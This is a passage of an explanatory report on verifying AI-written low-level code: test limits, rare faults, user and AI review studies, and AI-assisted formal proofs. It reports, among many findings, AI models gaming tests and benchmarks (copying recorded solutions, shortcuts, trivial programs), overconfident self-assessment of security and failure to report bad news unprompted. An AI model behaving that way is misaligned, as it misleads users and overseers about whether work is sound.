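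Fixing bugs as they appear does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli looked at a program from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last of those bugs would take hundreds of thousands of years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

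Strictly, the *n* in the 3/*n* limit also includes only tests of the current version. If an agent changes the driver after 300 successful connections, the count goes back to zero, because the change may have introduced a fault.

### Rare inputs and attackers

The limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Butler and Finelli describe reliability testing as running a system under its actual operating conditions. A router's owner may test it with two new phones, and a guest may later bring an old laptop that connects differently.

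Passing random tests doesn't show that code is safe from attackers, because attackers choose their inputs. Suppose a Wi-Fi driver mishandles one of the 4.3 billion possible values of a four-byte field in a packet. A test with a million random packets would miss the fault 99.98% of the time, and a household using the driver would probably never run into it by accident. An attacker who knows the value can trigger the fault every time with a single packet.

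A bug in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, caused errors far more rarely than that. Many kinds of cryptography use numbers hundreds of digits long. The computer splits them into pieces and carries from one piece to the next, as people do in long multiplication. In rare cases, OpenSSL's squaring function lost a carry and gave the wrong answer. The bug, CVE-2014-3570, had been in the code for ten years, according to the slides *Assessing and exploiting bignum vulnerabilities*.

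In its advisory, OpenSSL (2015) gave the chance that a random input would trigger the bug. When *p* is tiny, the chance of hitting it at least once in *n* tests is almost exactly *n* × *p*, so the odds for a trillion (10¹²) tests are easy to work out:

| Affected processors | Chance per random test | Chance of hitting the bug in a trillion tests |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit MIPS | 1 in 2⁶⁴ (1.8 × 10¹⁹) | About 1 in 18 million |
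| 64-bit | 1 in 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) | About 1 in 340 trillion trillion |

Testing found the bug anyway, when the developers of libsecp256k1, a cryptographic library for Bitcoin, checked their own arithmetic against OpenSSL's. Maxwell (2015), in *libsecp256k1 testing*, explains that they had constructed some of their random numbers to reach rare cases. When a very similar mistake had turned up in other cryptographic code, some people had said that only an audit could find it. The developers succeeded because they knew where this kind of arithmetic tends to go wrong, and a user without expertise lacks that knowledge.

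OpenSSL rated the bug's severity as low and knew of no way to exploit it, but such judgements can change. *Squeezing a key through a carry bit*, a 2017 talk at the 34C3 conference, describes another lost carry, in the Go language's cryptography code, that everyone had agreed was not obviously exploitable. Two researchers later used it to recover a complete key.

### What ordinary tests seldom reach

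In a driver, the rare event often depends on timing. Suppose a driver updates a list once a second, the update takes a microsecond, and an interrupt during that microsecond corrupts the list. If the device sends one interrupt a second, at random moments, the fault will appear about once every 12 days. At 10,000 interrupts a second, it will appear about once every 100 seconds. An owner who tests a router's driver when traffic is light will probably miss the fault, and the first large download may then crash the router.

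The errors in the Linux status-light drivers lasted for years partly because few people test unplugging a device while a program is still using it.

Power cuts are especially risky for file systems because saving one file can take several writes, such as storing the contents, recording the file's size and marking the space as used. A power cut between any two of these writes leaves the disk in a different half-finished state. Saving a file and reopening it tests none of these states, so de Grivel's ext4 driver, which had no journaling, could have passed that test every time.

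Manufacturers also change the chips inside a product without changing its name. The AI-written compass program that Zhao and colleagues tested worked on their board only because the board had a compatible copy of the chip. A home user usually owns one version of a device and can't test the code on the others.

### Tests that look harder for faults

A user can ask an agent to run more demanding tests, such as fuzzing, in which a tool runs the program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Modern fuzzers track which parts of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps it and makes variations of it, so the fuzzer can reach code that purely random inputs almost never would.

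The Fuzzing Project's *Fuzzing Math* reports that Ralph-Philipp Weinmann found the OpenSSL squaring bug again using the fuzzer american fuzzy lop. A fuzzer can detect a crash without help, but somebody has to specify how to recognize a wrong answer. For squaring, the test can also multiply the number by itself with the ordinary multiplication function and compare the two results. A test can also compare two libraries. *Fuzzing Math* compared OpenSSL with the library libgcrypt and found a new error in the function that raises one number to the power of another.

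Two programs can share a mistake, however. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. An agent that writes a second version of its code for comparison could easily repeat its error.

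Fuzzers also have trouble with some cryptographic code. In one test, a fuzzer run on OpenSSL's HMAC code, which authenticates messages, found only two paths through the program instead of the usual dozens. Constant-time code like this avoids branches, so the fuzzer has little to guide it.

A memory sanitizer adds checks to a program's use of memory and reports errors such as a use-after-free as they happen, even if the program would otherwise have kept running normally. KASAN, a memory sanitizer for the Linux kernel, could have caught the faulty light drivers, but only if a test had detached a driver and then tried to use its light. Sanitizers detect errors only in code that runs, so they are most useful together with a fuzzer or another method that reaches unusual cases.

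Published test vectors let users draw on expert knowledge they don't have. Wycheproof is a public collection of vectors that test for known cryptographic mistakes, and it includes forged signatures that a correct program must reject. Trail of Bits' *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025) describes two errors found this way in a JavaScript library. The library accepted some forged signatures because it lacked a check, and it could reject valid ones when the message's hash began with zeros. Vectors written by someone else can therefore catch the kind of forgotten check that Valsorda could not find by adding bugs to his own code.

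Published test vectors exist only for standard algorithms, not for a protocol that an agent has invented. A cipher can pass its test vectors even if the program calling it repeats a nonce.

Tests on real hardware can catch timing problems and differences between a chip and its documentation. An agent that controls a power switch can also test the code by cutting the power hundreds of times at different moments, but someone has to think of this test and buy the switch.

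An agent can set up most of these tests within hours, so they are worth requesting even for a small project. But the user still can't tell whether the fuzzer reached the code that handles hostile packets or only tested the settings page.

### Tests written by the agent

When one agent writes both the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect both. If the agent mistakes a sensor's Celsius readings for Fahrenheit, it will write a wrong conversion and a test that expects the wrong result. An agent can also look at what its program does and write tests that expect that behavior, even if it is wrong.

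Al Mamun and Uddin built SecGent, a system that reduces this risk. A testing agent reads the task and relevant entries from the CWE catalogue, then writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists. The tests cannot change once they are written. A coding agent writes the program without seeing them and receives only reports of what failed. The system accepts a repair only if it improves the result on one test without making the other worse.

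With Claude Sonnet 5.5, SecGent raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 81.2% to 92.1% on CWEval's own tests, which the agents never saw. Much of the gain may have come from the catalogue entries, since repairs after failed tests raised the success rate by at most 6.7% for any of the five models. Each task is also a single function, which is much easier to test than a driver.

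If an agent can see the score it has to improve, it may raise the score without improving the code. In the research Kadam reviewed, some repairs satisfied an automatic code checker but not human reviewers, and some models trained to score well learned to write trivial programs.

Kadam also had models revise their programs to reduce a static analyser's warnings, and accepted a revision only if the program still passed the visible tests. For the two models that were most accurate at the start, the share of programs passing a fuller, hidden set of tests still fell by up to 9.94 percentage points on HumanEval+, an older benchmark that the models had probably seen in training. There was no clear change on problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, so the effect may be much smaller on new work.

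Some models have passed tests without doing the task. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the coding test SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A new driver has no existing solution to copy, but an agent can still pass a weak test by taking a shortcut, as some smaller models did in Shah and colleagues' radio experiments.

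A test that the agent can neither read nor change is better evidence that the code is right than one it wrote itself. Users can run some of these tests without reading code, for example by trying the finished router with a friend's laptop that they never mentioned to the agent.

### Passing code that maintainers would reject

Professional projects do not accept code merely because it passes the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported to open-source projects. The maintainers did not know which solutions came from an AI.

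The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR scored models relative to that figure, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. Even with this adjustment, roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. These problems may not matter to a home user at first, though untidy code is harder to repair later. Other rejected changes did not properly fix the fault or broke something else, and the tests missed it.

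The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the original human fixes averaged only about 17 lines. The result is weak evidence of how often current models write bad code, but it shows that a benchmark's tests can miss faults a maintainer would notice.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark meant to measure what maintainers want. Open-source maintainers wrote its grading criteria, which cover correctness and design. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions earn a weighted score, so the result is not the share of changes a maintainer would accept. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it released the model in November.

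By comparison, Kadam reports that the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September. The tasks are different, so the gap does not measure how much bad code passed the older tests. But stricter grading can separate models that once looked similar. Gemini 4 Argon was seven points behind Opus 5.5 on the previous version of FrontierCode and 19 points behind on the new version, which has larger tasks as well as stricter criteria.

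Good criteria take time and expertise to write. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 developers spent over 40 hours on each task in the original benchmark. They were experts working on projects they already maintained. Someone who asks an agent for a Wi-Fi driver has neither that time nor that knowledge. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such tools, though these tools do not score well on its benchmark.

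### Tests that reject correct code

Correct code can fail a test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other tasks.

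In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that were not in the description. One test required a new function called "get_annotation", so a program that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also required fixes for two other bugs.

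Some models passed these unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description did not call for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's release notes, so it succeeded partly because it had already seen the answer.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. In 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers judged the main problem to be tests that could let an incomplete solution pass.

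These benchmarks had far more expert attention than the tests for a home project would get. If the user tells an agent to make every test pass, a wrong test can lead it to damage correct code. Suppose a test presents a smart lock with an expired certificate and is mistakenly written to pass only if the lock opens. The easiest way to pass the test is to remove the check on the certificate's date. The user would then see every test pass even though the lock had become less secure.

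## Can the user, or a second AI, catch the errors?

Users miss most errors that do not show when the program runs, and people who know less about programming miss more of them. In a 2026 experiment, beginners caught about one such error in six. Asking the AI how secure its own code is helps little, because the models researchers have tested this way were badly overconfident. It is worth asking a second AI to review the code because it can find real faults, though it may overlook the same things as the first.

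### Early experiments with AI assistants

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known experiment on users. The researchers gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 of them an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model. The other 14 worked without it, and everyone could search the web. The table shows how many solutions were secure.

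| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The groups were small, and the figures for signing come from one person out of 33 and three out of 14. When the researchers combined all the tasks and controlled for people's backgrounds, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The evidence of harm is strongest for encryption, where people with the assistant were significantly more likely to choose a trivially weak cipher.

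On average, the people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure on every task. One of them wrote tests for the assistant's signing code and submitted it once the tests passed. The tests confirmed that the code could sign messages, but it was insecure. The most common mistake in this task was using a poor source of random numbers, which came with the library the assistant had picked.

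*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect. The researchers gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, and half of the students received suggestions from another Codex model as they typed. Three of the researchers then spent a total of 66 hours reading all the programs for flaws. Functions that compiled had an average of 2.21 severe flaws in the assisted group and 2.09 in the other. The assisted group had slightly fewer per line of code. The researchers concluded that the assistant raised the rate of severe flaws per line by no more than 10%, if at all, but use-after-free errors were more common with the assistant.

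The two experiments may not conflict, because Perry and colleagues found no clear harm in their C task either. The encryption and signing tasks depended on choosing a safe library and safe settings, and the assistant often chose badly for people who could not tell. The shopping list task mainly required careful memory handling. Students without the assistant made about two severe flaws per function, so it had less room to make things worse. In the assisted group, 63% of the flaws were in code the students had written themselves. Both experiments are better evidence about people than about current AI, because the models they used are now four years old.

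### Professionals using newer assistants

Professional programmers also overlook security faults. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 of them two Java tasks: opening an encrypted connection to a server, and letting a program count a user's unread Gmail messages through OAuth, the standard that Cloudflare's library implements. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and the other without AI. They knew the researchers would judge security.

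With Copilot, 20 of 22 people produced a working program for the OAuth task, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. But none of the programs for either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, no program checked that the server's certificate carried the right name, so an attacker with a valid certificate for a different website could have posed as the server. Only four of the 44 people disagreed with the statement that they had solved this task securely.

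For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build a small website with a login, then scored the working sites from 0 to 5 for security. The average was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version of Google's Gemini and 2.26 with the paid version, but these differences were not statistically significant. AI seemed to help with storing passwords safely, the part of the task closest to cryptography. Of the sites built without AI, 40% stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those built with it.

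More experienced programmers built significantly more secure sites, whichever group they were in. Some background in security made no significant difference. Several experienced developers said they had used their own knowledge to check Gemini's suggestions. One participant trusted the code because they did not know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure. A home user with an AI-written driver also lacks the knowledge to judge its code.

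Everyone in these four studies could program. Some of the tasks involved cryptography, but none involved a kernel, a driver or firmware, where faults are harder to see and fewer people know what to look for.

### How closely people check an agent

People tend to look at code less when an agent does more of the work. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) compared programmers using a coding agent with programmers using an AI tool that does not act on its own. After reading the simpler tool's output, people looked next at the code 76% of the time and at the running program 8% of the time. With the agent, they looked at the code 32% of the time and at the running program 50% of the time. The most common pattern with the agent was to type a request and go straight to the program without reading the agent's reply or its code, as a user does who asks for a status-light driver and then watches the light.

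Scientists who write programs for their research can program but are seldom software specialists, which makes them similar to the web developer who takes on a driver. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports their answers to a question about how they check AI-written code. About 53% of the answers described running it, 19% reading it and 3% using a set of tests. Only 2% mentioned asking a colleague.

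Professional practice may be changing too. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) described experienced developers who planned the work and checked everything their agents produced. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of the developers surveyed agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. Of the 203 respondents, 56% inspected the changes an agent had made, 21% had another developer look at them and 12% used another AI tool.

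*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors people catch. The researchers had 36 people each complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements in the other two. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

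People caught and corrected 28 of the 71 silent errors. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill made a large difference:

| Python skill, by the person's own rating | People | Silent errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

There were few beginners and experts, so their percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents did not help people catch the errors. Time seemed to matter, since people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

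A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. People caught 12 of 24 silent errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the silent error. They also did better in the second half of the experiment, after the researchers had shown them which of their first three solutions were wrong. A home user rarely gets this kind of feedback, because a driver can pass its tests with no visible sign of a hidden memory error.

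### Learning while delegating

Users seem to learn to review code more slowly when they delegate the coding to an agent. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which developers worked with a programming library that was new to them, some with AI and some without. The AI group was not significantly faster on average. It scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the group that coded by hand scored 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, which sells coding agents. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill a reviewer needs most.

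Longer-term evidence shows a similar pattern for most people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose work showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except for those linked to elite competition teams. This is only a correlation, and people who were learning slowly for other reasons may have turned to AI more.

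Both studies compare people who use AI with people who write code themselves. A non-programmer who wants a Wi-Fi driver would probably not have written one by hand, so using the agent may not reduce how much they learn. But it's also unlikely to teach them enough to review the code.

For professionals, the loss matters more as their work shifts towards checking. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and coding sessions with 15 software engineers, found that people using AI think about security mainly when reviewing code and less while writing it. If the review consists of running the program, people may not think about security at all.

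### The AI as a witness to its own code

The user can also ask the agent how sure it is that the code is secure. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested whether such answers are accurate. The researchers had three models write Python programs for 100 security-related tasks and, in a separate request, estimate the probability that each program was secure. They then ran functional tests and attacks on the programs.

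A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the programs it gives an 80% chance of being secure really are. To measure this, the researchers sorted each model's programs into ten bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

error = sum over all bands of (*n* / *N*) × |*a* − *c*|

Here *n* is the number of programs in the band, *N* is the total number, *a* is the share of the band that was secure and *c* is the model's average confidence in that band. Suppose a model gives ten programs a 90% chance each of being secure and another ten a 60% chance each, and five in each group are secure. The error is (10/20) × 0.4 + (10/20) × 0.1 = 0.25, compared with 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

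| Model | Programs that were secure | Calibration error | Insecure, but the model was at least 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12–15% | 0.46 | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16–17% | 0.25 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5–7% | 0.41 | 38.3% |

Nearly all the error was overconfidence. The last column is a share of all the programs. Elsewhere in the paper, the figures for the same tasks are lower, between 9% and 17%. The researchers counted non-working programs as insecure, so some of the overconfidence was about whether the code worked. Leaving out programs that failed the functional tests reduced the calibration error by 31% to 39%.

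The models did worse when repairing known vulnerabilities in real projects. On the C projects, 8.7% of GPT-4o mini's repairs succeeded, and the model was at least 80% sure of almost all the repairs that failed. Many of the failed repairs stopped the project from compiling, which an agent would have noticed. But even among the repairs in all four languages that compiled, the calibration error was about 0.5 for all three models.

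Two of these models are small and date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may judge their own code better. But Sun and colleagues found that two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, do not reliably report bad news unprompted.

### A second AI as reviewer

Asking an AI to review code gets better results than relying on its first answer. One developer in the study by Mousavi and colleagues told Copilot to act as a security expert and write the connection code. The code it wrote accepted any certificate, so anyone could have posed as the server. When the developer asked Copilot to double-check, it corrected the mistake.

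The researchers then reopened the 38 saved conversations with Copilot and asked it to review and improve the code in each.

| Fault | What Copilot did when asked for a review |
|---|---|
| An outdated or unspecified version of the encryption standard | Corrected 13 of 14 cases |
| Accepting any certificate | Corrected the only case |
| Not checking the name on the server's certificate | Corrected 42% of cases |
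| Three protections missing from the OAuth programs | Neither corrected nor mentioned them |

In nearly half of the cases where Copilot did not add the missing name check, it advised the user to add one. A developer could act on that advice, but a non-programmer would have to recognise that the work was unfinished and ask again. Copilot was best at replacing wrong code and worst at noticing missing code. The experts had also overlooked something missing, the address check in Cloudflare's library.

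CIPHER's judge, GPT-4o, did better. It had a long list of faults to look for and caught most of the ones experts had identified. Models have also found faults in real low-level code, such as Valsorda's signature program and the FreeBSD network driver. Those bugs had visible symptoms, so a person already knew that something was wrong, whereas a reviewer looking for a silent use-after-free has no such clue.

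Telling a reviewer which weaknesses are relevant helps, but a user without expertise cannot do this. Al Mamun and Uddin partly automated this step in SecGent. A model first generates a hypothetical insecure version of the requested program, which SecGent then uses to search the CWE catalogue. On 119 tasks, the top five results included the correct weakness 89.1% of the time, compared with 47.1% when searching directly with the task's description. In the remaining 10.9%, the model that writes the security test is not given the relevant weakness.

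False alarms also do more harm when the user cannot read code. An expert can dismiss a wrong finding, but a home user will probably ask the agent to fix it, and the fix may break correct code. Siddiq and colleagues had their three models repair programs the models were unsure about, in up to three attempts. The models made at most 2.4% of these programs secure. Two of the models broke about 70% of the programs that had worked, and Gemini broke 7%.

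These results look much worse than Copilot's, partly because the researchers repeated the functional tests on every repaired program, whereas Mousavi and colleagues mainly report whether Copilot removed the fault. Unlike an agent, the models in the repair experiment also could not run their code. Still, the user should repeat all the functional tests after each repair, including the ones that passed before.

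### When two reviewers make the same mistake

A second reviewer is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. The chance that both miss a flaw is

P(both miss it) = P(first misses it) × P(second misses it, given that the first did).

Suppose two reviewers each miss 15% of flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. If the second misses half of the flaws that the first missed, both will miss 7.5%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, both will still miss 15%.

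In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, which shows that people can make related mistakes even when they work apart. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people go wrong in the same places. Two reviewers with good individual records can therefore both miss an error much more often than those records suggest.

AI models have even more in common, since they learn from much of the same public code. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that most of the 32 models they tested, from seven developers, kept writing code with the same two weaknesses. One is log injection, in which a program copies outside text into its log without removing line breaks. A visitor to a router's network could give a phone a name containing a line break and extra text, and the log would show that text as a separate, false entry. The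 other lets an attacker add lines to the hidden instructions that a web server sends with a page.

These are shared errors in writing code, and a model may recognise in a review an error it made when writing, as Copilot did with the certificates. But the three models that Siddiq and colleagues tested, each from a different developer, also shared a failure in repairing code. None of them repaired any vulnerability that required replacing an unsafe function with a different one. They usually kept the unsafe function and added superficial checks around it.

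Part of the cause was that the researchers had asked the models to preserve what the program did. When they explicitly allowed changes that might break compatibility, GPT-4o mini removed 35% of these vulnerabilities and Gemini 42%, although many of the programs then stopped working. Two reviewers can therefore both fail because the user gave them the same bad instructions. If the user describes a café router as a home router, for example, a model from another company will also be wrong about who can reach the router's USB socket.

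The flaws that remain in AI-written code are also the ones the agent found hard to detect, because it has already avoided or repaired those it recognised. A similar model reviewing the code is therefore likely to miss more of them than its score on an ordinary test would suggest. A model from a different developer may do better, but the results for log injection show that models from different developers can miss the same kinds of flaws.

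### Attackers can use the same tools

Flaws that a review misses matter more if attackers can search for them with little effort. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. A driver with few users may once have been too obscure to be worth an expert attacker's time, but automated searches could weaken that protection.

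The agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is reassuring for people who use well-maintained products, but less so for someone running an AI-written driver, who has to do part of the security work alone.

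## How much low-level code can now be proved correct?

In 2026 two researchers and a team of AI agents took 102 days to prove that a small but complete operating system kernel, including its disk driver, works as specified. Another group's AI system proved a widely used cryptographic library correct in half a day, for under $500. The kernel and the library are both tiny compared with Linux, and in both projects experts wrote or approved the statement that the AI had to prove.

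### How a proof works

Suppose a Wi-Fi driver copies a network's name from a packet into memory. A name can have at most 32 bytes, so the driver sets aside 32. The packet gives the name's length in a single byte, which an attacker can set to any number up to 255. If the number is above 32 and the driver copies that many bytes, it will write past the end of the space.

The function below copies `n` bytes from `src` to `dst`, which are separate areas of memory. It includes the notes that a proof needs.

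```
copy(dst, src, n)
    requires   n ≤ length(dst) and n ≤ length(src)
    ensures    the first n bytes of dst equal the first n bytes of src

    i := 0
    while i < n
        invariant   i ≤ n
        invariant   the first i bytes of dst equal the first i bytes of src
        dst[i] := src[i]
        i := i + 1
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, which must be true when the function starts. The "ensures" line is the postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. A loop invariant is a statement that is true each time the program returns to the top of the loop. These notes have no effect when the program runs. They are there for the checker, which has to establish five things:

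| Claim | Why it is true |
|---|---|
| The invariants hold before the loop starts | *i* is 0, so no bytes have to match yet |
| Every read and write stays inside its memory | Inside the loop *i* < *n*, and *n* is no greater than either length |
| Each pass keeps the invariants true | The pass copies one more byte, so *i* + 1 bytes match, and *i* + 1 ≤ *n* because *i* was below *n* |
| The postcondition holds at the end | The loop stops when *i* is no longer below *n*. Since *i* ≤ *n*, *i* must equal *n*, so *n* bytes match |
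| The loop ends | *n* − *i* shrinks by one on each pass and cannot fall below zero |

Together these arguments cover every possible name and length, which no set of tests could do. In languages such as Dafny and Verus, the checker turns each claim into a formula and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for values that would make the claim false. If the solver shows that none exist, the claim is proved. If the programmer had written "while *i* ≤ *n*" by mistake, then with *n* = 32 the loop would write a 33rd byte into a space for 32, and the check would fail.

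The checker also examines every place where the driver calls the function. There, the checker must prove that *n* is at most 32. It can't, because the packet's length byte may be as high as 255, so it reports an error until someone adds a check that rejects longer names. Forgotten checks like this are hard to find by testing or reading, as Cloudflare's experts and Valsorda discovered.

Other tools, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, require the person writing the proof to spell out more of the steps, which a small program then checks. This takes more work, but Tan (2026) explains in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that it allows a wider range of mathematical reasoning.

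With either kind of tool, the user does not have to read the proof or trust its author, because the checker rejects a faulty proof whether a person or a language model wrote it. This makes the method especially attractive for AI-written code, since a model that gets most of its proofs wrong is still useful if it can keep trying until one passes.

### What people proved without AI

Before AI could help, proofs like this took years of expert work. The best-known example is seL4, a very small kernel whose proof a team in Australia completed in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C but left out the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly, which is code written as individual processor instructions. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of C it covered. The project took about 25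 person-years, including research and new tools. Proving the C code uncovered 144 defects, after earlier use of the kernel had revealed 16.

Different projects have proved different properties:

| Software | What the proof covers |
|---|---|
| seL4, a kernel | The C code does only what the specification allows, never crashes and never gets stuck in an endless loop |
| CompCert, a C compiler | The processor instructions it produces behave as the C program does |
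| HACL*, a cryptographic library | The results are correct, there are no memory errors, and the steps in the source code do not depend on secrets |
| Fiat-Crypto, which generates arithmetic code for cryptography | The arithmetic is correct |

Firefox uses code from HACL*, and Chrome uses code from Fiat-Crypto, so many people already rely on proved code without knowing it. A proof like Fiat-Crypto's rules out errors such as the lost carry in OpenSSL. But none of these proofs would stop an application from reusing a nonce.

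Most software has no such proof because writing one takes so much work. Tan reports that published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, and large projects often took experts years.

### How well AI writes proofs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) measured how often models could write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification, which the paper calls "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, mostly for single functions. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which adds proofs to the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. These rates are not a strict comparison of the languages, because the three sets of tasks overlapped only partly, but Dafny and Verus use solvers that automate much of the work a Lean author has to do by hand.

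Those figures are now out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks from the benchmark. Yao's system could search a library of existing mathematics, read the checker's messages and call the model up to 50 times per task, whereas Bursuc and colleagues had allowed five attempts on most tasks. Smaller models can also do well on modest problems. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave models programming-contest problems in ordinary English. Gemma 4 31B, which can run on a powerful home computer, produced Dafny programs that passed the checker for 10 of the 11 problems.

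Proving things about existing code is harder, because the author cannot change the program to make the proof easier. *AUTOSPEC*, a benchmark by Li and Wang (2026), tests eight AI agents on 159 Rust programs, which a tool translates into Lean. The researchers wrote the specifications by hand, and each agent could use its tools up to 100 times per program. The table shows the share of programs that each of four agents proved correct.

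| Model | Small programs (87 lines on average) | Larger programs (289 lines) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2% | 50.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.8% | 9.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.2% | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Claude Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, so in under a year Anthropic's models went from proving almost none of the programs to proving most of them. Some of the weaker scores are due more to unfamiliar tools than to poor reasoning. When Li and Wang gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a general guide to the translation tool's library, with no solutions in it, its total rose from 17 programs to 51.

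These programs sort lists, search graphs and multiply matrices, which is still far from what drivers do. The translation tool does not accept "unsafe" Rust, the part of the language that can bypass its memory checks, and drivers need that part to reach a device's registers. The translation also treats decimal numbers as exact and many whole numbers as unlimited in size, so a proof could miss an integer overflow.

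With an expert's guidance, models can prove much more complicated algorithms correct. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 algorithms from the scientific literature, many within hours to a few days. A person approved each specification before the proof began and changed the strategy when the agent got stuck. The project did not cover memory management or other low-level details.

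### Cryptographic code

AI has also proved cryptographic code correct in a library that real products use. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system the researchers used on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library in the messaging app Signal. They supplied specifications for the library's public functions, mathematical facts to assume without proof, and the order in which to prove the parts. Claude Fable 5 then wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours for $467, without changing the library's code. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took 62.3 hours and cost $857.

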